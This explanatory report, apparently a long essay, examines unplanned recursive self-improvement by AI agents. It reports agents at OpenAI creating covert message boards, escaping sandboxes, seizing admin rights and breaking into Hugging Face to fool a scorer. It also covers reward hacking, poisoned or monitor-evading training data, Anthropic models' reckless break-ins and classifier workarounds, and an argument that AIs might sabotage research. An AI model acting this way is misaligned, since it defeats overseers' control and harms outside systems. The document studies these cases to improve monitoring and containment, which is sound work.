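Anyone reading a text can see an instruction in it, but researchers have also found traits that pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to them. This is called *subliminal learning*. In the original experiment, summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too, although there was no mention of cats in the numbers.

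In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tried the same thing with ordinary sentences. A model instructed to love a particular animal paraphrased text without changing its meaning, and training on the paraphrases made a second model up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal. This happened even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so a person reading the training data for content would not have caught it.

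It is unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap way of retraining a model that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the old ones unchanged. If that is right, a frontier developer that retrains all of a model's weights faces less risk than a small company that uses LoRA to save money, as the forecasting company might.

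#### Rewards for cheating

A loop that rewards passing tests can also reward cheating on them. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a newsletter, describes a study in which researchers first taught a model about ways to fake a passing test, such as ending the program early. These descriptions made up 1% of the documents in that stage of training. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic that allowed such tricks. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to lie about its goals, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. The bug-fixing agents could develop the same behavior if passing tests raises their score.

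#### Data that passes screening

Developers screen training data to catch this sort of problem, but screening has limits. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data had to get past a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against that monitor. With enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

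Nobody is trying to corrupt an accidental loop, so we can't use this result to estimate how often the same thing would happen by chance. The monitor was also only one of several defences. But a loop can put some of the same pressure on a screen without any bad intent. If an agent gets its rejected examples back and rewrites them until they pass, the examples that survive will include more of whatever the screen tends to miss.

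Data that is harmless when a developer checks it can also become harmful later. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a model on examples of cheating, all paired with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before training. The rate rose to 16% when clean examples with a normal instruction made up 80% of the data. The model apparently learned from the contrast to link bad behaviour to the unusual instruction. Its behaviour under a normal instruction did not change, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. In a loop that adds new data every month, a clean batch could bring out a flaw in an earlier one.

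More encouragingly, the spread of such flaws seems partly predictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained models on narrowly harmful data and measured how badly they behaved on other prompts. The models behaved worse on prompts that were closer to the training data, by the original model's internal measure, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A developer could therefore concentrate its tests on prompts that resemble the new data, though Clarke and colleagues' result suggests it should also vary the instructions.

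### Whether an AI would avoid improving itself

Some people doubt that AI would let itself be drawn into self-improvement at all. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that an AI able to build a more capable AI would have the same reason to be wary of doing so that people have. The new system may not share its builder's goals and could push its builder aside. Salib, a law professor, writes of what AI would "fear" or "want", but says these words can be metaphors, since the argument only requires the AI to act as if it had such feelings.

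One of the argument's three claims is that an AI would have good reason to fear even an improved version of itself. Training the new version on the same rewards might not remove the danger, because training often produces a goal slightly different from the one it rewards. Salib cites an AI that was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were always scarce in training. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. If an AI like this trained a successor, the successor could learn yet another goal, and the AI would have no way to check, because nobody knows how to read a model's goals from its weights.

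Salib also claims that an AI would probably recognise this danger before it could improve itself safely. An AI could acquire the three relevant abilities in any of six orders: seeing the risk, making a stronger AI, and aligning that AI with its own goals. If it learned to align its successors early, it would have no reason to hold back. But Salib expects the easier abilities to come first. Most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that acquired the abilities in that order would put off improving itself until it had solved alignment, so progress should level off at around human ability, at least if the AI had some control over it.

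Salib's remaining claim is that AIs could jointly hold to such a pause. There would be few of them at first, and they might be able to inspect each other's code, whereas rival companies and governments can't inspect each other's intentions. The AIs might even corrupt data or add bugs to researchers' code to stop people from building stronger AI, so a developer should not be entirely reassured even if Salib is right.

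The opposing view is that greater ability helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that whatever you want, "you can probably better achieve it if you make yourself smarter". *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same idea and adds that an unmonitored loop could cause a system's goals to drift and its safety constraints to erode.

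These views are partly compatible, because some improvements are much riskier for the AI than others. Faster chips, better information or a narrow helper would probably not change its goals. The AI could also make copies that delete themselves after finishing a task. Salib accepts that better hardware is a fairly low-risk route, but points out that building it would take many steps in the physical world, where people might notice. He adds that a very large increase in speed might still change how an AI behaves. An AI could improve a lot through safe changes before it faced the choice that Salib describes.

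Events since 2024 don't offer much support for a pause. Salib noted that year that GPT-4 could already explain the danger. AI systems have since taken on a large share of the work of building their successors, and agents retrain other models when people ask them to. Salib could answer that today's systems have not reached the level the prediction is about, or that they have no stable goals to protect, but either answer would mean that we can't rely on their caution now.

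Neither side says much about a process in which no AI is trying to improve. Salib says an AI might improve by a fluke, perhaps through outside selection, but expects this to work less reliably than deliberate research and excludes it from the definition of self-improvement. Salib also calls it "a serious danger" that people might use narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals to improve AI, and acknowledges that self-improvement could be easy if it happened by accident or while an AI pursued some other goal. Salib rates that scenario as moderately or highly dangerous.

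The claim that ability is always useful applies to an agent that trains a helper, because the agent has a task and the helper makes it easier. Fear would do little to prevent this, since a model that sorts complaints is no threat to anyone. Neither argument is very relevant to the forecasting company, because the agent that saved the script was solving a forecasting problem, and the monthly job that made the script run regularly is an ordinary program with no goals.

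An agent might still notice the loop and hold back, as we would expect from Salib's argument. But each agent sees only its own task and the folder, so it would have to infer the rest of the loop. If it stopped saving useful tools or dropped a promising method, its runs would succeed less often and contribute fewer examples to the next round of training. The company's retraining would gradually remove that caution, just as it removes refusals.

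## Examining incidents in which agents gained ability unplanned

Like the agents at the invented bug-fixing and forecasting companies, real agents have built up a shared store of tools and discoveries that nobody planned. The best-documented case is OpenAI's, from the spring and summer of 2026. It ended in a break-in at another company. The break-in got most of the attention, but the events of the two months before it are more important for understanding accidental self-improvement.

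### Four questions to ask about an incident

1. *Persistence.* Could later runs use what an earlier run had gained? A trick that disappears when its task ends can't build up.
2. *Weights.* Did training on those runs change a model? If it did, deleting the agents' files no longer removes the gain.
3. *Successor.* Was the resulting system more capable than it would otherwise have been? Training can make a model more inclined to cheat without making it any better at its work.
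4. *Compounding.* Was the new system also better at producing the next one? Without this, the process isn't recursive.

A yes to the persistence question is weak evidence of accidental self-improvement on its own, because any team whose agents keep notes would answer yes. Accidental self-improvement also requires a more capable successor that nobody intended to build. The successor can be a better scaffold, like those in Weco's AIDE² experiment, so the model's weights don't have to change.

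Each answer also needs a comparison. A folder of clever scripts doesn't show that agents work better with it than without it, and a new model may outperform the old one entirely because of ordinary training.

### OpenAI's message board

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reports that Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. OpenAI published a technical report three weeks later.

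The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. Most were supposed to work alone and many had no internet access, but they could fetch software from Artifactory, a shared package store that OpenAI ran. They could also write to the store, so each agent could see files that others left there.

Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report. The 11 June entry comes from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which is based on the Black Hat video.

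| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During a training run, an agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through the store. It fails, but leaves a file there. |
| 12 May | Another agent, whose task depends on a missing file, leaves a note asking other agents for it. |
| 13 May | More agents find such notes and start to write their own. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board. |
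| 11 June | OpenAI starts training a "highly persistent" model, which has access to the messages left by earlier models. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the store. Security staff trace an alert to the message board but let the evaluation continue. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the store. OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the board. |
| 7–8 July | Evaluations resume, and agents start a new board by writing messages in folder names. |
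| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it realises that its own agents were responsible. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. |

Some staff therefore knew about the board well before the break-in. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They removed it only as a side effect of rebuilding the store. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

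OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' messages and written reasoning from the week of the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read this material, and warned that its analysis probably contained errors it had not caught.

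The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent on the board while it was active. Other agents also delegated parts of their work. Some recruited agents that had little budget left, persuading them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest.

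OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to cheat by looking up solutions. METR, however, found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden text, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, reported in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that the full chain of events took three million GPU hours, which is the best-known figure for its scale. (A GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI models.) That is about 1,700 chips running continuously from early May to 19 July, or roughly three-quarters of the chip time estimated earlier for training Kimi K2.5. JFrog did not explain how it got the number or whether the number includes ordinary training that would have happened anyway. Even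 if the figure is several times too high, the agents had far more compute than a person with a few rented chips.

### What lasted and what reached the weights

The gains persisted because agents on the board shared scripts, passwords and ways of reaching the internet, which later agents could use. Some of this also passed between models. On 19 July, agents from another internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. But much of what lasted was access rather than general ability, since a stolen password only helps an agent in one place.

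Agents also left messages outside Artifactory. In September, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that agents had turned a wiki for programmers into another message board. Researchers found more than 15,000 edits there. When the moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents made backups and told each other where to find them. The researchers inferred from usernames and server records that the agents were OpenAI's, and people familiar with the matter told Reuters the same. OpenAI said the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face.

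In early August, it was still unknown whether any of this had affected a model's weights. Turing Post's *Did OpenAI’s Agents Start Recursively Self-Improving?* answered "not yet", and noted that OpenAI had said it trained a model while the board was available, but not whether runs that used the board had contributed to later training. If those runs had scored better, training would have made future agents more like them.

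OpenAI's August report partly answers this. The company reviewed the written reasoning of agents in training and found that, in rare cases, they had improvised ways to communicate when they had no official tool for it. This happened in several models, including the one behind most of the break-in. According to the report, training then reinforced the behaviour, which probably made it easier for agents to think of using the store as a message board.

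In one of the training runs that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Agents also tried more often to probe the surrounding computer systems. OpenAI thinks the communication began when it deliberately trained agents to work together through an official tool. The agents then carried the habit over to tasks they were meant to do alone.

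The habit therefore did become part of the model's weights, but it is less clear that anything agents had learned from the board did. OpenAI has not said how many rewarded runs had used the board, or whether they scored better than similar runs that had not. The July runs were evaluations, which do not normally change a model, so the model probably learned nothing from the break-in itself.

OpenAI unintentionally ran the same test as deleting the forecasting company's folder when it wiped the board. Agents started a new board about a day after evaluations resumed, and OpenAI confirmed that it had trained their model while the old board existed. We would expect this if the habit was in the weights. But agents had invented the first board in May without an earlier one to learn from, and in July they again had very hard tasks and a store they could write to. As Turing Post points out, they may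 have had the same idea again. To find out which explanation is right, OpenAI would have to give the same tasks to a model that had never trained alongside a board.

### Whether the result was a better successor

A model that is quicker to leave notes for other agents has changed, but it isn't necessarily more capable. The best evidence of a real gain is METR's finding that the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This was a gain for the group, and it depended on the board. Some of the agents' experiments required one agent to sacrifice its own task, which a lone agent can't usefully do.

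Higher scores would not be strong evidence of greater ability either. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found the hidden text, so an agent could have passed with an answer worked out on the board. If that happened in training, training would reinforce the run as a success even though the model was no better at the task. The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. METR never saw them find a general way to fool the scorer, and it could not tell how much the coordination had helped or distracted them.

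The same problem arose in training when OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a weakness in the test set-up, copied the original and earned a reward for it. Copying a program teaches a model little about writing one, but breaking into where it is stored takes skill, so this kind of training may have made the model a better hacker.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar in scale. Training alongside the board may have contributed to this difference, but OpenAI had also deliberately trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The difference could also reflect the number of agents launched from each model, which METR's report doesn't give.

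The research model may also have successors that outsiders know nothing about. OpenAI stopped work on "derivative models" on 25 July, so it had already started building on the research model, but it has not said what those models could do. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the research model had contributed to production models less directly, for example by generating their training data.

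There is no evidence of compounding. Nearly all of the agents' research was about fooling the scorer, and nobody has shown that the agents improved a training method or designed a better model. If they had fooled a scorer during training, they would have made the next version of the model more likely to cheat.

OpenAI has separately described an internal model that sometimes considered, during training, how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, or asked the company to leave its output out of training. In others, it went ahead with the behaviour anyway. An agent that reasons like this could try to influence its successor on purpose, which would not be an accident in the sense used here, though its influence would not necessarily make the successor more capable.

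### Anthropic's incidents and the Mythos 5.1 monitoring

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

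These incidents come close to only one of the four questions, persistence. The uploaded package could outlast the run, but it would be a gain only if later agents found it and used it to do something they otherwise couldn't. A break-in doesn't change a model's weights unless the developer later trains on the record of it. The incidents are very little evidence of self-improvement, though they are serious evidence about containment and recklessness.

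METR mentions that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Those cases would be more relevant here than a break-in by a single agent, however damaging the break-in was.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found workarounds of classifiers and permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. These differ from unplanned gains in ability, because a workaround normally ends with its task and getting past a check does not make a model more capable. This evidence does not support answering yes to any of the four questions.

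The rate could still grow if Anthropic trained later models on successful runs without filtering out the workarounds. Suppose one run in 10,000 uses a workaround, and those runs succeed one and a half times as often as the others. If each monthly retraining reproduced workarounds in proportion to their share of successful runs, as at the forecasting company, they would appear in more than 1% of runs after twelve months. Nothing suggests that Anthropic trains its models this way, but a low rate is reassuring only if the developer keeps successful runs that used workarounds out of the training data.

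Cheating rates also depend heavily on the setting. In July, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs on the institute's own cybersecurity tests and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. The institute tested older models on harder tasks and counted attempts per run rather than per output, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. They do suggest that a low rate in everyday use is a poor guide to what a model will do when it is stuck.

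### A warning or a security failure

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, told colleagues to remember it as the "first true AI safety incident". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thinks OpenAI is wrong to still treat the problem as mostly prosaic. Most of these warnings are about losing control of agents in general, but one could make a similar case about accidental self-improvement. Agents built a shared memory that nobody had planned, OpenAI trained models while it existed, and the training rewarded some of the behaviour that sustained it. This went on for weeks at a company with plenty of compute, even though some of its staff had seen the shared memory.

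On the other reading, this was a security failure and involved no self-improvement. *Black Hat OpenAI Presentation Digs a Deeper Hole*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, argues that OpenAI discovered the problem through an outage instead of its monitoring, then rebuilt the store without stopping agents from writing to it. On this view, the board's return was predictable and needs no special explanation. Leaving notes is also ordinary behaviour for agents. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* makes this point about a similar case, arguing that such notes probably weren't part of a plan to help agents on other tasks.

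The test conditions also support this reading. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that customers' models normally have, and it gave the agents very large budgets for tasks that may have been impossible. It later found that running the benchmark with ChatGPT's usual instructions and scaffold could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The original instructions would help outsiders judge this result, but OpenAI's report leaves them out, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

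Poor security explains how the agents could communicate and get out, but not why serious unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. Willison, in *My comment on Now we have a timeline*, suspected early on that training was the key to what went wrong, and OpenAI's later findings largely support this. The incident therefore involved an unplanned habit that spread through training, as well as a break-in. But nobody has shown that this habit made any model better at useful work or at building AI, so calling it self-improvement would go beyond the evidence.

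OpenAI could settle much of this with records and models it already has:

- *Rewards.* It could compare training runs that used the board with runs that attempted the same tasks without it. If the board users earned no more reward, training had little reason to favour the board.
- *A control model.* It could repeat part of the training with a store that agents can't write to, then test both models alone on tasks with no way to cheat. If the model trained with the board did better, there was an accidental gain in ability. If it was only quicker to set up a new board, the training had taught it a habit.
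- *Descendants.* It could list every model that learned from the research model's weights or outputs and say how each performed on AI research tasks.
- *Changes to training.* It could check whether any agent altered training code, data or scoring, and whether later models were better at making such changes. This is the only item on the list that could show compounding.

The control model would be expensive, but the other checks mostly need access to records. US Representative Casar complained in a follow-up letter to OpenAI that the company had not even said how many times its models had gained unauthorised internet access from training or evaluation environments.

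OpenAI has since published more about containment than about what its models learned. Its October paper, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, lists communication across isolated tasks among the weaknesses that OpenAI's own testing agents found. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the work that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations began inside the company in November. Their work covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They would be well placed to check the rewards and the descendants if OpenAI gave them the training records.

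## Preventing, noticing and stopping an unplanned loop

Some of OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board weeks before the break-in, so noticing a problem isn't always enough to stop it. An unplanned loop needs a capable agent, a task or training process that rewards gains in ability, some way for the gains to last, and a company that doesn't notice or act in time. Few companies will give up capable agents, so most measures address the other three conditions.

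### Before the agents start

An agent in an isolated environment can't reach the internet, other company systems or spare chips, so it has nowhere to leave a discovery for later agents and no hardware to train a helper on. Isolation often fails through an ordinary mistake, such as the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's four break-ins. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that agents had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, and that Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

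Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A model with those faults is more likely to use any gap that a mistake leaves. Isolation also doesn't prevent improvements that the developer makes itself. For example, the forecasting company's monthly job would collect successful runs whether or not the environment was sealed.

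Removing shared writable storage stops gains from lasting, because each agent then starts with only what the developer gave it. But anything that one agent can change and another can read will serve as storage. OpenAI's agents used a package store, then folder names, and, in another case, a public wiki. Shared notes also save a lot of work, so many companies won't want to ban them. Those companies could let agents propose tools and have a person move the good ones into a library that agents can read but not edit. The reviewer would probably still have approved the forecasting company's script, because it worked well.

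A compute budget limits an agent's ability to train a helper or run its own experiments. The limit has to be very low to matter, because the helper that sorted customer complaints cost only a few dollars to run. A budget also has no effect on compute the company has already approved, such as the chips for a monthly retraining job.

The developer should also keep the scoring program and the answers where agents can't edit them. Otherwise, as Pu and colleagues warn, a higher score may reflect only a change in what the test measures. The main benefit of this protection is that people can trust a rise in the score. It also stops the loop from rewarding one kind of cheating, but the loop still rewards real gains. An accurate score could even make a loop stronger, since it picks out the methods that work.

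### While the agents run

For every training example, a company should record which run produced it, which model and tools that run used, and which shared files it read. With these records, the company can keep a lasting trick from being trained into the next model. The forecasting company could have left out every run that used the shared script, and retraining would not have spread the habit of small trials. Records help less with traits that pass through innocent-looking text, although the company could still tell which model wrote it.

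Limits on agents starting other agents keep one agent from turning a good idea into a hundred parallel experiments. They would have done little at OpenAI, where the agents assigned work to other agents that OpenAI itself had launched. A useful limit would have to cover assigning work by message as well as starting new copies.

Alerts on unexplained jumps in ability are meant to help people notice a loop in time, but they can miss one that improves a model gradually. At the forecasting company, the success rate went from 40% to 50% in the first month and then to 52%, 54% and 55%. An alert set at five points a month would have gone off in the first month, while the gain was still stored in a folder, but not in later months, as the gain moved into the weights. The company would do better to keep a copy of the original system and run it on each month's new tasks. By the fourth month, the current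 system's success rate would be 15 points higher than the original's.

Lermen argues that false alarms make people complacent, and that a true alarm doesn't show them how to fix the problem. Monitoring can also be missing, as in a case Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report where, according to Mowshowitz's summary, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argued in December that laboratories had quickly tightened containment after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with the models' capabilities.

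### How quickly reviewers would find a problem

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, reviewers read 400 of them at random, and ten runs a day show a problem. Each of those ten has a 4% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all ten is 0.96^10, or about 66%, so reviewers read at least one on about 34% of days. Over a week, the chance that they read at least one is about 94%.

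That assumes reviewers recognise the problem when they see it.

| Problem runs per day | How often a reviewer recognises one | Found within a day | Found within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Always | 34% | 94% |
| 10 | Half the time | 18% | 76% |
| 10 | One time in ten | 4% | 24% |
| 1 | Always | 4% | 25% |

The third row may be the realistic one for an unplanned loop. A reviewer at the forecasting company would have read about an agent that tested ideas efficiently and saved a useful script, and would probably have been pleased.

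A week's delay is short for a model that retrains every month but long for one that retrains every night, since there is a 66% chance that nobody has read any of the first day's problem runs before they enter the weights. An agent that rewrites its scaffold every hour would produce 168 versions in a week. At the doubled pace of general progress that METR estimated for Anthropic, a week's delay also allows as much progress as two weeks did before.

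Reading runs at random wastes most of the reviewers' time. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 runs leave behind anything that later runs or training can use, and the ten problem runs are among them. Reviewers who read 100 of those 500 would find at least one problem run on about 89% of days. This is a quarter of the work of random reading and gives a much better chance of finding a problem, but it depends on the company knowing every place where an agent can leave something.

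Companies can also use AI to review more transcripts than people could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts, but it relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

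The wider search is reassuring about break-ins, which leave traces like web addresses, but an unplanned gain in ability leaves no such traces. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and a model that retrains monthly would have had seven successors by then. Lermen expects people to read a shrinking share of the agents' output, because the output grows with compute while the number of readers doesn't. If current trends continue, a thousand full-time readers could read less than a millionth of it by 2030.

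### Before the next model

Testing each successor makes it harder for a new ability to go unnoticed. The tests should cover abilities that nobody trained for, especially AI research, and the company should write new tasks each time in case the old ones are in the agents' notes or the training data. Testing can't help a company that never thinks to look for these abilities, like the bug-fixing company from the beginning.

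An ordinary test can't show whether the improvement process itself has improved. Pu and colleagues recommend testing this with *paired continuations*, in which developers start from the same saved version, continue once with the old improvement procedure and once with the revised one, on equal budgets, and compare the results. The forecasting company could run its original retraining job and the one its agent had rewritten on the same data. If the rewritten job produced a better model, the agent had improved the process that makes its successors. A company could learn this before the next generation, but it would have to pay for two training runs, and a model that recognises the tests could still spoil the comparison.

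Requiring human approval for every training run prevents successful runs from leading automatically to new weights. Anthropic's rules already include a similar check at a later stage, a review before a new model enters internal use, according to its August risk report. Approval fails when it becomes a formality. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares the approver to a judge deciding on bail after opaque software has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI arguing about an even more capable one.

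At the forecasting company, the person approving the fourth month's run would see the same job as in the third month, with a note that it now runs faster. Approval would be a better safeguard if that person also had to review the comparison with the original system and every change agents had made to the training code, and could refuse without having to explain a missed deadline.

### Halting, rolling back and reporting

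Stopping the agents and the training breaks the loop at any stage, but someone has to do it. At OpenAI, that took about a month after security staff traced an alert to the message board. A company can reduce the risk of such a delay by writing down in advance who may stop a run and what obliges them to stop it, such as the discovery of any unapproved channel between agents.

To remove gains that have already lasted, a rollback has to cover everything that stores them. If the forecasting company restored its original model but left the shared folder alone, agents would find the script again, and the next retraining would restart the loop. If it deleted the folder but kept the current model, the success rate would stay at 55%. The company needs matching old copies of the weights, scaffold, memory, tools and training data, and it has to know which copies predate the loop.

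Pu and colleagues also warn that a system able to revise its own improvement process might revise the procedures for auditing it or rolling it back. Those procedures should therefore be out of the agents' reach. The survey also reports that there is little evidence on whether repairs last in later versions. Lermen is more pessimistic about much stronger systems. A misaligned system that is clearly superhuman might resist correction and prevent its own replacement, and then reverting, retraining and pausing might no longer be possible.

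Reporting an unplanned loop comes too late to stop it, but helps other companies know what to look for. Companies have reasons to delay reporting. Moody (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seemed to have known about its agents' use of the German wiki many months before the public did. Other developers' security teams would have wanted to know that those agents had imitated the site administrator's username by swapping one letter for a Cyrillic lookalike.

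### Where routine development ends

No company will apply all these measures to every script an agent writes, so companies need a rule for when to apply them. When the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, began a project on this with an $875,000 grant, it said there were no agreed signals for when self-improving behaviour should lead to closer monitoring.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, project lead Jackson separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and looks for the configurations of models, tools and people that call for stronger safeguards. The same model could be on either side of the line, depending on the configuration. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* focuses on systems "that can modify their own behavior" and plans to set risk thresholds for them, along with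 ways to monitor them and escalate problems.

On that description, a model that writes code for engineers to review is doing routine work, while an agent that rewrites its own scaffold is not. Shared memory is harder to classify. In the first month, one of the forecasting company's agents saved a script that changed how later agents behaved, but plenty of harmless systems keep notes. Pu and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which self-improvement becomes recursive once a system also revises the mechanism that governs its later updates. A system can meet this definition even if a person still approves each change. The forecasting company's system would meet it in the fourth month, when an agent rewrote the retraining job.

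The narrower line is easier to apply, but by the time a system crosses it, the gains have been in the weights for two months. It would be safer to start keeping records and testing successors as soon as agents' work can reach a later version without a person choosing it, and to require approval and a tested rollback once agents can edit the training process.

Agreement on anything stricter seems far off. Conitzer describes a working group at an October event held by FAR.AI, where participants tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. They filled a spreadsheet with suggestions that ranged from reducing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes, which Conitzer did not think was a joke. Conitzer believes the participants disagreed because they were imagining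 very different outcomes.

### Whether to start before a rival does

A company that discovers a loop may not want to stop it if it expects a competitor to start one anyway. Conitzer analyses this as a game between two players who each decide whether to begin recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1, but each process that starts does expected damage *r* to both players. In one version, two processes do twice the damage. In the other, either every such process ends in disaster or none does, so a second one adds no risk. The table gives one player's result.

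| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start, if risks add up | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Hold back, if risks add up | −*r* | 0 |
| Start, if the danger is shared | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |
| Hold back, if the danger is shared | −*r* | 0 |

When the risks add up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the rival does. If *r* is 1/4, both should start and both are better off. If *r* is 3/4, each still does better by starting, but they end up with −1/2 each, when they would have had 0 if neither had started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma that people often have in mind when they talk about an AI race. If *r* is 3/2, starting is a mistake even for a player who cares only about itself. The dilemma exists only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1, so someone who thinks the danger is much greater than the benefit can't use it as an excuse for starting.

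The shared danger is a better excuse for starting. With *r* at 3/2, a player who holds back gets 0 if the rival also holds back, but −3/2 if the rival starts. A player who starts gets −1/2 in both cases. Each should do whatever it expects the other to do, so "both start" and "neither starts" are both stable. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles, the other may as well enjoy candles too, because if the house is that flammable, the first neighbour's candles will burn it all down anyway. They could have got into this absurd position gradually, by lighting tiny candles for years and continuing when the shops sold only huge ones.

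The table also implies that when the danger is shared and *r* is above 1, a player does better to start if the rival's chance of starting is above (*r* − 1)/*r*. That threshold is one in three when *r* is 3/2, so a fairly mild suspicion is enough, and it rises to 90% when *r* is 10. Good evidence that a rival is holding back could therefore change what a company does, and the evidence has to be strongest when the companies think the danger is moderate.

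The model simplifies by assuming that both players suffer the same damage, that neither otherwise gains or loses from the other's success, and that each makes one clear choice. Conitzer says that in reality there may be no clear moment of choice, though a well-defined red line could create one. An unplanned loop is an obvious example, because nobody decides to start it, and by the time a company has to choose, the loop is already fixing bugs or cutting forecasting errors. Conitzer concludes that we don't understand the risks well enough for anyone to call starting safe.

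### What developers have promised

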